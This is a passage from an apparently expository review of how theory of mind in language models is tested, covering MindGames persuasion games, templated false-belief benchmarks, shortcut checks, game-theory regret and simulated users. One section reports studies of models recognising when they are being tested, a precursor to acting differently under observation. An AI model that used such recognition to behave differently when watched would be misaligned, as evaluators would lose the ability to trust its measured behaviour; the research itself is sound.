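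But HIDDEN adds several demands at once. The persuader has to ask questions, remember the answers, combine them with its own list of facts and hold back its pitch until it has done so. Moore and colleagues concede that o3 may have failed because of limits in multi-step planning or working memory, or because it lost track of what it did and didn't know. None of these weaknesses is specific to reasoning about minds, and any of them might also lead a model to recommend a train without first checking the timetable.

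They also concede that the classifier may have misread some messages. Misread disclosures would hurt a persuader in both conditions, so only misread questions could explain much of the gap. They concede too that o3 may have been badly suited to such an unhelpful partner. People usually volunteer relevant information, and a model trained on their conversations may wait for hints that this target never gives. That would be a weakness, but a different one from having no causal model of other minds.

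Results from some altered versions of the game are also evidence against a complete inability. When a new format or an example led o1-preview to ask more questions, it won far more often in HIDDEN, so it could evidently use the answers once it had them.

Success in HIDDEN is ambiguous too. A short program could ask the two standard questions in its first message, calculate the target's choice for each of the 16 possible sets of hidden facts, and disclose a set that leads the target to choose A. It would win nearly every game but would no more understand other minds than the robot that raises its arm at a red dot understands mirrors. The researchers acknowledge that beating the chance baseline doesn't rule out simple rules of this kind. People who win are much more plausibly thinking about the target, since nobody gave them such a program, but their score alone doesn't establish it.

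The human scores are also hard to explain. Anyone who can win in HIDDEN should find REVEALED easier, because the questions have already been answered. The researchers predicted this in 2025, but people scored 22 per cent in REVEALED and 29 per cent in HIDDEN, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.071). In the follow-up, they say that an agent that relies on planning theory of mind should gain only a little from REVEALED. They offered this interpretation after the result, and it isn't the most natural one. People in REVEALED lost nearly four in five games even though they had all the information they needed, and they still asked the target 3.4 questions per game.

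Moore and colleagues suggest that people may use the same strategy in both conditions, make poor use of the extra information, or struggle with the task for other reasons. A persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information, and they suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions. If so, the scores underestimate human ability in both conditions, and people's lead over o3 in HIDDEN would probably be larger in an easier game.

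The evidence best supports a claim about behaviour. Given these instructions and no examples, o3 rarely gathered the information it needed from a partner that volunteered none, but it could usually choose the right disclosures when someone else had gathered that information. The stronger claim, that o3 lacks planning theory of mind, requires ruling out the other explanations listed in the paper.

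### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of MindGames on the models of 2026. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest alternative, a test that reverses the Sally story. The model has to give Sally a false belief rather than read that she has one, for example by sending her out of the room before it moves the marble. Each task sets one or more such goals, which the model pursues by moving objects and directing characters between rooms.

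GPT-5, released in 2025, achieved about 80 per cent of the false-belief goals and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 48 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 per cent. GPT-5 also completed 74 tasks even though it got at least one question wrong in a matching spectator test for each, so a model with a poor spectator score can still plan well.

These results don't contradict the o3 scores. The characters in this test do whatever the model tells them and know only what it has let them see, so the model never has to ask them anything. In that respect the test resembles REVEALED, where o1-preview and o3 were already better than people. No one has tested whether a current model would first ask the MindGames target what it likes, though doing so would take only 200 games per condition.

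## Templated scenarios: checking what the stories can support

The games in MindGames all come from one template, and many spectator tests also build their stories from a single template. A good score shows that a model can handle scenarios built from that template. Whether the score supports a wider claim depends on what the template holds fixed and whether a model can find the answers without reasoning about beliefs.

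### How a causal template produces items

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built a test called BigToM from a causal template, a plot whose slots are variables linked by cause and effect. One of their scenarios is about a barista called Noor:

| Variable | How the scenario fills it |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor works in a busy coffee shop |
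| Desire | She wants to make a drink with oat milk |
| First action | She fills a pitcher with oat milk |
| First belief | She believes that the pitcher holds oat milk |
| Event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk |
| Perception | Noor sees the swap, or she does not |
| Later belief and action | The model has to infer one or both |

The researcher varies whether Noor sees the swap and keeps the rest of the story the same. If Noor sees it, she now correctly believes that the pitcher holds almond milk. If she doesn't, she still mistakenly believes that it holds oat milk.

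Forward inferences run from cause to effect. In the simplest kind, the model reads whether Noor saw the swap and answers what she believes is in the pitcher. A harder question asks what she will do next. The story doesn't give her later belief, so the model has to work it out on the way:

P(action | perception, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | perception)

The sum covers both of Noor's possible beliefs, that the pitcher holds oat milk or that it holds almond milk. Suppose she missed the swap and a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to her still believing it holds oat milk. The model also assigns a probability of 0.95 to her using the pitcher if she believes this, and 0.1 if she believes it holds almond milk. The probability that she uses the pitcher is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. A wrong answer about her action can come from the probabilities for her belief or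 from those for her action given each belief, and the belief question helps show which.

Backward inferences run from effect to cause. In another scenario, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The story leaves out whether she saw the octopus, but her dive suggests that she didn't and that she still expects a pearl. Gandhi and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of item because the model has to infer a perception and a belief together.

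GPT-4 filled the slots, and the researchers combined its sentences into 25 conditions for each of 200 scenarios. That makes 5,000 items, but a score on them is based on only 200 independent scenarios. Two members of the team checked 100 of the scenarios. One judged that 92 per cent followed the assigned structure, and the other judged that 96 per cent did.

### What the template gains and what it fixes

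The main benefit of templates is that every item has a matched control, like the true-belief version of the Sally story. In another control, the event changes nothing relevant, as when a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink.

Earlier templates had weaker controls. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) trace them to a 2018 collection of stories modelled on the Sally–Anne test. The stories were so formulaic that another team replaced them in 2019 with ToMi, which adds distracting sentences and varies the order of events. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in ToMi. Gandhi and colleagues add that its stories often leave it unclear who saw what, strain memory, and lack control conditions.

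BigToM avoids this ambiguity by fixing more of the story. Each story has one main character with one belief, which one event may make false. Each variable gets exactly one sentence, and in the forward items a sentence states whether the character saw the event. But that sentence also allows a shortcut. A model could choose the new milk whenever it reads that Noor saw the swap and the old milk whenever it reads that she didn't. A model using this rule would pass both the true-belief and false-belief versions, because the rule depends on the sentence that differs between them. The rule can't be applied to Mei's story, which has no such sentence.

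### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

The best-known dispute about shortcuts began in February 2023 with the first version of Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which reported that GPT-3.5 performed at the level of nine-year-old children. Later that month, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) altered two of the stories in four ways each. One was the story of Sam and the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each alteration should have changed the answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the old one.

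*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's objection that Ullman had selected two of his 40 tasks. Two hand-picked tasks can't establish how often a model fails, but Ullman was arguing that one failure can outweigh many successes, as it does for a program that only looks up its multiplication answers. However, his measurements were sensitive to small changes in formatting. He had to correct an early version of the paper because a stray double space in one prompt had changed GPT-3.5's answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

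Kosinski then made his test much stricter. Each task now has eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three controls in which the belief is true, and a copy of all four with, for example, popcorn and chocolate swapped. In the controls, Sam looks into the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside and she believes it. The model completes two prompts for each scenario, one about the bag's contents and one about Sam's belief, and has to get all 16 right. Tossing a coin for each answer would get all 16 right once in 65,536 tries, on average.

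The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 75 per cent on this stricter test, while the GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested solved only 20 per cent of the tasks. Ullman's suspicion was therefore largely right about GPT-3.5, but it didn't settle the question for GPT-4. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) want further controls to rule out associative learning, as researchers on animal minds try to do.

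Three years later, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, in case the originals were in newer models' training data. They tested four reasoning models, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, on the new stories. The last column of the table averages the marks the four models lost on the two questions in each story.

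| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Four newer models: marks lost |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 95% | 6% |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 19% |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 97% | 6% |
| The character filled and labelled the container herself or himself | 87% | 13% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 88% |
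| The object sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 100% |
| The character hears by phone about the move | 97% | 0% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | not reported |

Claude lost no marks on the five alterations that the models mostly passed, but lost 30 per cent of the marks on them when its reasoning was switched off. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding a solution they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Each row is based on a single story, so the pattern across rows is more informative than any one figure.

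### Whether altered stories test something else

A model may fail altered stories for reasons unrelated to understanding other minds, such as a poor grasp of transparency. Gandhi and colleagues found some support for this explanation, because GPT-4 made fewer errors when a line stated that the character could see through the object. Ullman conceded that the failure with "on" and "in" might reflect poor understanding of the scene.

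This reply fits only three of the eight alterations: the two with transparent objects and the one in which the object sits in plain view. It can't explain why GPT-3.5 expected Mark to look for the cat in the basket when Mark himself had moved it to the box. The reply fits the newer models much better, since they still fail two of those three alterations and pass nearly all the others.

Even those two failures are doubtful. In Ullman's cat-on-the-basket story, John looks around the room when he returns, and the model's errors with transparent containers persisted when Ullman added a similar sentence. De Haan and colleagues left such a sentence out. Their character has only just come through the door, so a sensible reader might expect him to believe for a moment that his flower is still where he left it. Anyone who alters a story needs to check the answer key with human readers.

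The reply also depends on the original stories being a purer test of belief reasoning than the altered ones. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They examined the inner workings of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, and found components that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The model relies on these components for false beliefs and also for out-of-date photographs like the one in Zaitchik's control story. The finding doesn't rule out additional machinery specific to beliefs. But if the ordinary Sally story depends partly on general reasoning, an evaluator can't dismiss altered stories just because they do too.

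### Patterns that only a machine would use

An average score can hide a shortcut that the matched controls would reveal. De Haan and colleagues reproduce 2025 results on a reworded version of ToMi, where o1-preview scored 68 per cent overall and GPT-4o about 60. O1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones, while GPT-4o got 39 per cent of the false-belief questions and 81 per cent of the true-belief ones. Yet both scored 98 per cent on a corrected version of BigToM. O1-preview may tend to treat characters as mistaken, a bias some psychologists suspected in children who fail true-belief tasks. Or the reworded stories, like the originals, may leave it unclear who saw what.

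A bias can look like superhuman skill. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 comparison with 1,907 people, found that LLaMA2 models outperformed people only on a test of recognising faux pas. Follow-up items that varied how likely the speaker was to know the offending fact showed that this advantage was illusory. The models may simply have tended to assume that the speaker didn't know.

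Shapira and colleagues looked for such biases in 2023 and 2024 by writing adversarial items, which are meant to defeat likely shortcuts. Their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, is named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. According to Soubki and Rambow, the best model answered 70 per cent of the team's 183 handwritten false-belief questions correctly. On a separate set of faux pas stories, the best model scored 40 per cent and people scored 82 per cent. Hu and colleagues, who also criticise the wording of one item, report the team's conclusion that shallow heuristics could explain the models' apparent ability.

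Soubki and Rambow surveyed 16 studies that introduced tests of theory of mind. Almost all had checked their items for faults that a person would notice, but fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. None of the studies that looked for such patterns found a model that outscored people. This is suggestive at best, because the tests also differ in difficulty and the survey's human scores for four of them are guesses.

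They therefore trained three small, old models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5) on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. None has more than about 250 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so a high score is unlikely to come from sophisticated reasoning about minds. On two benchmarks where no model had beaten people, accuracy stayed between 49 and 66 per cent. On BigToM, it reached 97 per cent without the sentence stating the character's first belief and 93 per cent with it. On SimpleToM, another set of stories written by a language model, it was between 97 and 100 per cent.

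Either BigToM and SimpleToM are unusually easy or they contain regularities that a small model can learn. The experiment doesn't identify these regularities or prove that a large model uses them when it answers without training. But it considerably weakens the evidence from BigToM, because the 14 models in the 2025 results all scored between 94 and 99 per cent on the corrected version. The check also takes so little computing that anyone who publishes a templated test can run it first.

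### Training on one template and testing on another

A model that has learned to track beliefs from one kind of story should improve on other kinds too. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.1 for using the required format.

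The training material came from three sources, with 900 examples from each. HiToM has templated stories in which people enter rooms and move objects, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories that a program selects for their difficulty. The team used a fourth set, OpenToM, only for testing. Its stories are longer, follow the Sally–Anne pattern and were written by a language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

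| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 |

Training on a single source raised the score on that kind of story by at least 27 points, but it raised the OpenToM score by less than one point and usually lowered the scores on the other two sources. Across all seven combinations of the three sources, the highest OpenToM score was only 61.8 per cent. The gains also didn't carry over to a different type of question. After training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, the model scored 91.5 per cent on them, but when it had to list which characters knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0.

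The strangest result came from HiToM, which tests chains of beliefs about beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the ball is, and a second-order question asks where Sally thinks that Anne thinks it is. Before training, the model scored 66 per cent on first-order questions and 34 per cent on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73, 78 and 87 per cent on them and 94 per cent on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut its first-order score to 35 per cent. If the model had been learning to follow beliefs about beliefs, the longest chain should not have become the easiest. Sarangi and Salam suspect that it learned a regularity in the templated stories that helps more as the chains get longer, but they don't identify it.

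The study shows that a model can master a template without getting much better at related tasks. It used only one small model and a few thousand examples, so it can't show that larger models would also fail to generalise. A company that trains its model on Sally stories and then reports a higher score on Sally stories has shown very little, and would need to report the score on a family of stories that it kept out of training.

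### Choosing stories because a model fails them

ExploreToM, a generator that Sclar and colleagues released in 2024, searches for stories on which shortcuts fail. A program builds plots and looks for ones that models get wrong, and a language model can then expand the bare plot into a fuller narrative. The search can be rerun for each new model, so the test is less likely to become too easy than a fixed list of stories. A later version has models act in the stories.

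Stories selected because a model got them wrong allow a fair ranking only of models that weren't used to select them. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 generated stories correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 100 stories that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0 per cent on them and the second about 90 per cent, although they are equally good. The selected stories can show how a model fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary ones.

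A story can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Sarangi and Salam counted only 70 per cent of the examples they drew from ExploreToM as requiring genuine theory of mind; simpler tracking of mental states could solve the other 30 per cent. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) checks where the difficulty lies with a tool, PDDL-MIND, that parses the story and tracks the state of the world for the model. Scores rose substantially with the tool, whereas many errors should have remained if beliefs were the main obstacle. This suggests that the benchmarks had largely been testing whether models could keep track of who and what was where.

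### Situations the template cannot express

A search can only find stories that the template can produce. PDDL-MIND requires a formal list of the actions that a benchmark's stories allow, with the conditions and effects of each action. This list is useful even without running the tool, because an evaluator can try to write real situations that the claim is supposed to cover using only what is on the list.

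Many situations won't fit BigToM's template, in which a belief becomes false because something changed while the character wasn't watching. The bank customer who misread a letter had a false belief from the start, and a pupil may simply think that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Neither of them missed an event. The template also leaves out partial evidence. Noor, the barista, either sees the milk being swapped or doesn't, whereas a real barista might hear the fridge door, notice that the milk looks thin, and start to wonder.

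MindGames also has limits. A target cannot care a little about safety and a great deal about speed, and every game is solved by getting the target to learn exactly two particular facts. Both limits remain when the cover story changes to, say, ocean energy or school lunches.

If most misunderstandings at the bank come from misread letters, even a perfect BigToM score is poor evidence that a model will notice them, because BigToM's template covers beliefs that start out true and go out of date. More stories from the same template won't help, so the evaluator can either restrict the claim to beliefs of that kind or write a second template for beliefs that were wrong from the beginning.

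### When a model recognises the test

A stereotyped story is also easy to recognise. De Haan and colleagues found that models' written reasoning sometimes described an item as a classic false-belief test. Claude did this with the flower that had moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, then gave the classic answer, which the researchers marked wrong. This is what one would expect if recognising the plot had prompted the answer, but one such remark doesn't prove that recognition caused the error, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers doubt that recognition explains the models' success overall, because the models also did well on less familiar kinds of task.

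Recognition could also change a model's behaviour by leading it to expect a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

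The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest release did best in each of the three commercial families. Among Anthropic's models, for example, scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because asking about testing suggests the idea to them. They didn't measure whether recognition changed the models' behaviour or report a separate figure for theory-of-mind stories.

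Such stories have at least two features that could reveal that they are tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of cues that includes rigid formatting, such as multiple-choice questions, and memories of well-known tests. A Sally story with two answer options has both. Rewording the story may not hide that it is a test, since a model can remember the plot as well as the words.

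An evaluator can look for an effect by putting the same beliefs into an ordinary request. A user might write: "I refilled the pitcher with almond milk while Noor was at the till, and she's about to make an oat latte. Anything I should do?" A good answer is to warn Noor, which requires the model to realise that she doesn't know about the almond milk. If a model passes the BigToM version and fails this one, recognition may have helped it, but the request also requires the model to raise the problem unasked. A third version that keeps the natural wording and also asks directly what Noor believes would help separate the two explanations.

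## Idealised rational targets: what a programmed partner leaves out

A template can supply an answer key only if its characters behave predictably. For example, Noor reaches for the pitcher because she wants oat milk and believes the pitcher holds some. If she were just as likely to pour the milk down the sink, no single answer about her next action would be right. Interactive tests need the same predictability, so evaluators often program a partner that chooses rationally.

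### Why evaluators assume rational choice

In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Once an evaluator has fixed what an agent believes and wants, only one choice is right (ties aside), and a program can find it for thousands of items. The MindGames target is a simple version of such a program. It assigns an unknown effect a value of zero, which is also the expected value for an agent that thinks a proposal is as likely to raise an attribute as to lower it.

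Rational choice also underlies an influential account of how people read minds. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled mind-reading as inverse planning. A planner goes from beliefs and desires to an action, while an observer works backwards from the action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Van Duijn and colleagues list Baker and Saxe's Bayesian approach among the frameworks for giving computers a theory of mind. In symbols:

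P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is how probable the observer thought the belief and desire were before seeing the action. The term before it is where the observer assumes the actor is rational. Commonly, the probability of each action is set proportional to exp(β × EU), so better actions are more likely but not certain. When β is 0, the actor chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

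Suppose Maya wants a quiet café. The Anchor is usually quieter than the Bell, but tonight it has a brass band, and an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Maya has heard about it. Then she walks into the Bell. Let the café she believes to be quieter be worth 1 to her and the other 0, and let β be 2. She picks the one she believes to be quieter with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, so:

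P(she has heard | Bell) = (0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76

Her choice raises the observer's estimate from 30 to 76 per cent. If Maya always chose the best option, the estimate would rise to 100 per cent, and if she chose at random, it would stay at 30. An observer therefore has to assume some rationality to learn anything from what people do. When the target is perfectly rational, an observer does best by assuming perfect rationality. A model that allows for carelessness, as it should with people, will draw weaker conclusions than the target's behaviour justifies.

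### What the naively rational target excludes

The target in MindGames is naive as well as rational. A listener who was only rational, and who knew that the persuader wanted A, might wonder why it never mentioned B, but the target doesn't. Each of its properties excludes something that people do, and some of these exclusions make the game easier while others make it harder.

The target's values are fixed, so a persuader can't change what it cares about, as advertisers and campaigners often try to do with people. In the losing game described earlier, the target disliked fast development. When o3 argued that faster progress would shorten "the wild-west phase", it received only the stock reply. Fixed values make the game harder for a persuader that relies on such arguments, but easier for one that asks questions, because the target's answers about its preferences stay true until the end of the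 game.

The program also assigns these values at random, so that no single pitch works on every target. One target disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. A sensible guess about what a real teacher or parent wants is often right, but such guesses don't help with these targets.

**The programmed listener is never suspicious**, which makes the game much easier. In the worked game, the persuader wins by keeping quiet about the facts that make B the best choice. A wary listener would ask about B, and the persuader would lose by answering fully and truthfully. Wary listeners may also discount praise from someone with an obvious interest. To persuade them, a speaker has to consider what they believe about the speaker's motives, and MindGames doesn't test that.

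The target never volunteers information about what it values, which makes the game harder. A person might reveal her values unprompted, for example by asking which proposal would do most for the environment. The target's honest, clear answers partly make up for this, since people may not know what they want or may be too embarrassed to admit it.

The target ignores flattery, emotion and appeals to authority, so a persuader that depends on them will find the game harder. It also ignores courtesy. In one game that Moore and colleagues print, a human persuader got the target to rate the persuader's favourite option as highly as its own, then suggested that they agree on it since they both liked it. The target kept its earlier choice, as it does in every tie, so the persuader had to find another fact. A person who rated the two options equally might well have agreed.

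The target's replies are scripted. It repeats every fact it registers, so a persuader can check exactly what it has understood, which is rarely so easy with people. But it can't make small talk. When one participant wrote "Hello?" and another wrote "thank you", both received a stock reply explaining that the target will answer questions about what it knows and likes. This reply gives a hint to a persuader that has wasted a message, but it also makes it fairly obvious that the partner is a program, and the persuader may then treat the conversation as a puzzle.

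These effects work in opposite directions, so the persuader could do better or worse with people than its score against this target suggests.

### A partner that answers only direct questions

The target's silence may be a particular problem for language models. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that conversation rests on a cooperative principle: speakers contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, which means trying, among other things, to be truthful, relevant and informative enough. Suppose a traveller asks a clerk whether the 9.15 goes to York. "No" may be true, but a cooperative clerk adds that the 9.40 does. Travellers expect this, so they also learn from what a clerk leaves out, and will probably take "no" on its own to mean that there is no other train to York soon.

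The MindGames target doesn't volunteer objections or explain its preferences. In the game that o3 lost, the target repeated the opening facts about speed and trust, although it disliked both. A cooperative listener would have objected, so a persuader that expects cooperation could easily take the lack of an objection for agreement. O3 recommended A twice more and ended its third message by asking if the target had any questions, which is a reasonable way to bring out a person's doubts. The target replied that it preferred B and C to A, but didn't explain why.

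This mismatch may explain part of o3's failure in HIDDEN, as Moore and colleagues concede. It can't be the whole explanation, since people are also used to cooperative partners and they did better. But people could learn the target's habits from one game to the next, which o3 could not. An evaluator could add a sentence to the instructions saying that the partner volunteers nothing and answers only direct questions. If o3 then asked the right questions and won, its original failure would look like the result of a wrong expectation about the partner. If it still didn't ask, that expectation would no longer explain the failure.

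### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) and functional theory of mind (adapting to one). Psychologists who test people can usually assume that someone who predicts a partner's move will act on the prediction. *Position* argues that this assumption fails for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only prediction.

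They measure literal theory of mind by the distance between the partner's actual and predicted actions, which in their experiments is simply the percentage of moves the model gets wrong. For functional theory of mind they use regret:

Regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over all rounds

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, and r*ₜ is the reward of a player that responds optimally to this particular partner. Van Duijn and colleagues also calculate what the regret would have been if the model had always made the best reply to its own predictions. When the actual regret is much higher, the model has failed to act on those predictions. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

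The partners were about as simple as possible. Each one made the same move in all 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would average a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
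| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but still did about as badly as a random player. In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues found that common open models chose the three moves about equally often. No opponent can exploit this equilibrium strategy, but it is a poor way to play against someone who always chooses rock.

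Mixtral showed the same gap in two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players gain only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mixtral predicted more than 97 per cent of its partners' moves in both games, but its regret was about ten times what it would have been had it acted on those predictions.

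The researchers then told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. Its regret per round was still 0.24 in rock, paper, scissors, 1.34 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learning program, which had to learn its partner's habits itself, had regrets of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.09 in the same games.

This result makes the gap harder to interpret. When the partner's next move is already known, a model only has to find the best reply in a table of payoffs, so failing at that isn't a problem specific to reasoning about other people. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over long prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an added instruction to maximise points, Llama 3's regret fell from 0.77 to less than 0.25 when they removed either the payoffs or the record of earlier rounds. Regret therefore measures ordinary decision-making as well as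 adaptation to a partner, much as HIDDEN also measures ordinary planning.

The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite gap. It played better than the learning program but predicted fewer than two-thirds of its partner's moves. With partners that reacted to its moves, it did better than the program in the Battle of the Sexes and much worse in the other two games. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other. Another possibility is that a model's answers about its partner do not reliably reflect the information it uses when it plays.

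Some critics would say that equilibrium play is the rational ideal, so the models did nothing wrong. Riemer and colleagues accept this for a closed system of AI agents, but not for models that deal with people, who often play suboptimally. They answer the objection that a little training would close the gap with the point that most companies don't retrain a model for each user. Both replies are reasonable. But "broken" is too strong a word for a benchmark whose makers claim only that a model predicts what people will do, though it fits when someone uses the score to claim that the model will treat people appropriately.

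These experiments used models that are now old. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a form of hide-and-seek in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. Some of the programmed opponents estimate what the model will do next and update the estimate after every round. The more advanced ones also treat the model as a player that is learning about them. The program records each estimate, so the researchers know exactly what the opponent predicted.

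When given the opponent's update rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly at 96 per cent of the 54 points tested. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant answer of 50 per cent, with a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.013. When given the correct belief, it chose the best action in 96 per cent of decisions, up from 67 per cent, again in a small test of 54 decisions. Like o3 in MindGames, GPT-5.4 was better at using information about its partner's mind than at obtaining it.

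Asking for a prediction before each move helped in some cases. Against one of the more advanced opponents, it raised GPT-5.4's result by 9 points per 50-round match when the model played hider, but produced no clear gain when it played seeker.

### Targets played by language models

A language model could also play the target. It would sound more natural than a script and cost much less than a person. Evaluators of customer-service agents already use simulated customers. Researchers have compared these with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or an order.

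Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. Of the messages people wrote, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 per cent and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers also tended to give all the details at the start and to stay cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of its tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

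More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. A prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator more humanlike in some respects, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Four models that other teams had trained to simulate users or behave more like people still didn't match people.

The choice of simulator can change the result too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. People also played the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded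 31 per cent of the time with people. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the agent fails some tasks five times by chance and does better on the next attempt.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap between simulated and human results was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

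Of the habits a simulated target might have, volunteering information would most undermine a game like MindGames. If the target announced what it liked and knew, the HIDDEN condition would become much like REVEALED, and a model could win without asking any questions.

Simulated targets may not make decisions as people do, either. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models through 12 classic experiments on humans, including trust and bargaining games. The best simulated participants scored 0.265 for how closely their effect sizes matched those found in people, while an ideal human replication would score about 0.93. A second score, for whether models and people showed the same effects, was lowest in the strategic games. Giving the models an age, gender and occupation improved this score for nine of the ten, but adding a life story did not reliably improve it further.

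*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' choices in economic decision tasks often fit rational-choice theory better than people's do. A target simulated by a language model could therefore be as unrealistically rational as a programmed one, and the evaluator could no longer calculate its choices in advance.

Hullman and colleagues also warn against trusting a model in one setting because it resembled people in another. In the largest comparison they discuss, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects from 156 studies, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. For firm conclusions, they prefer statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one.

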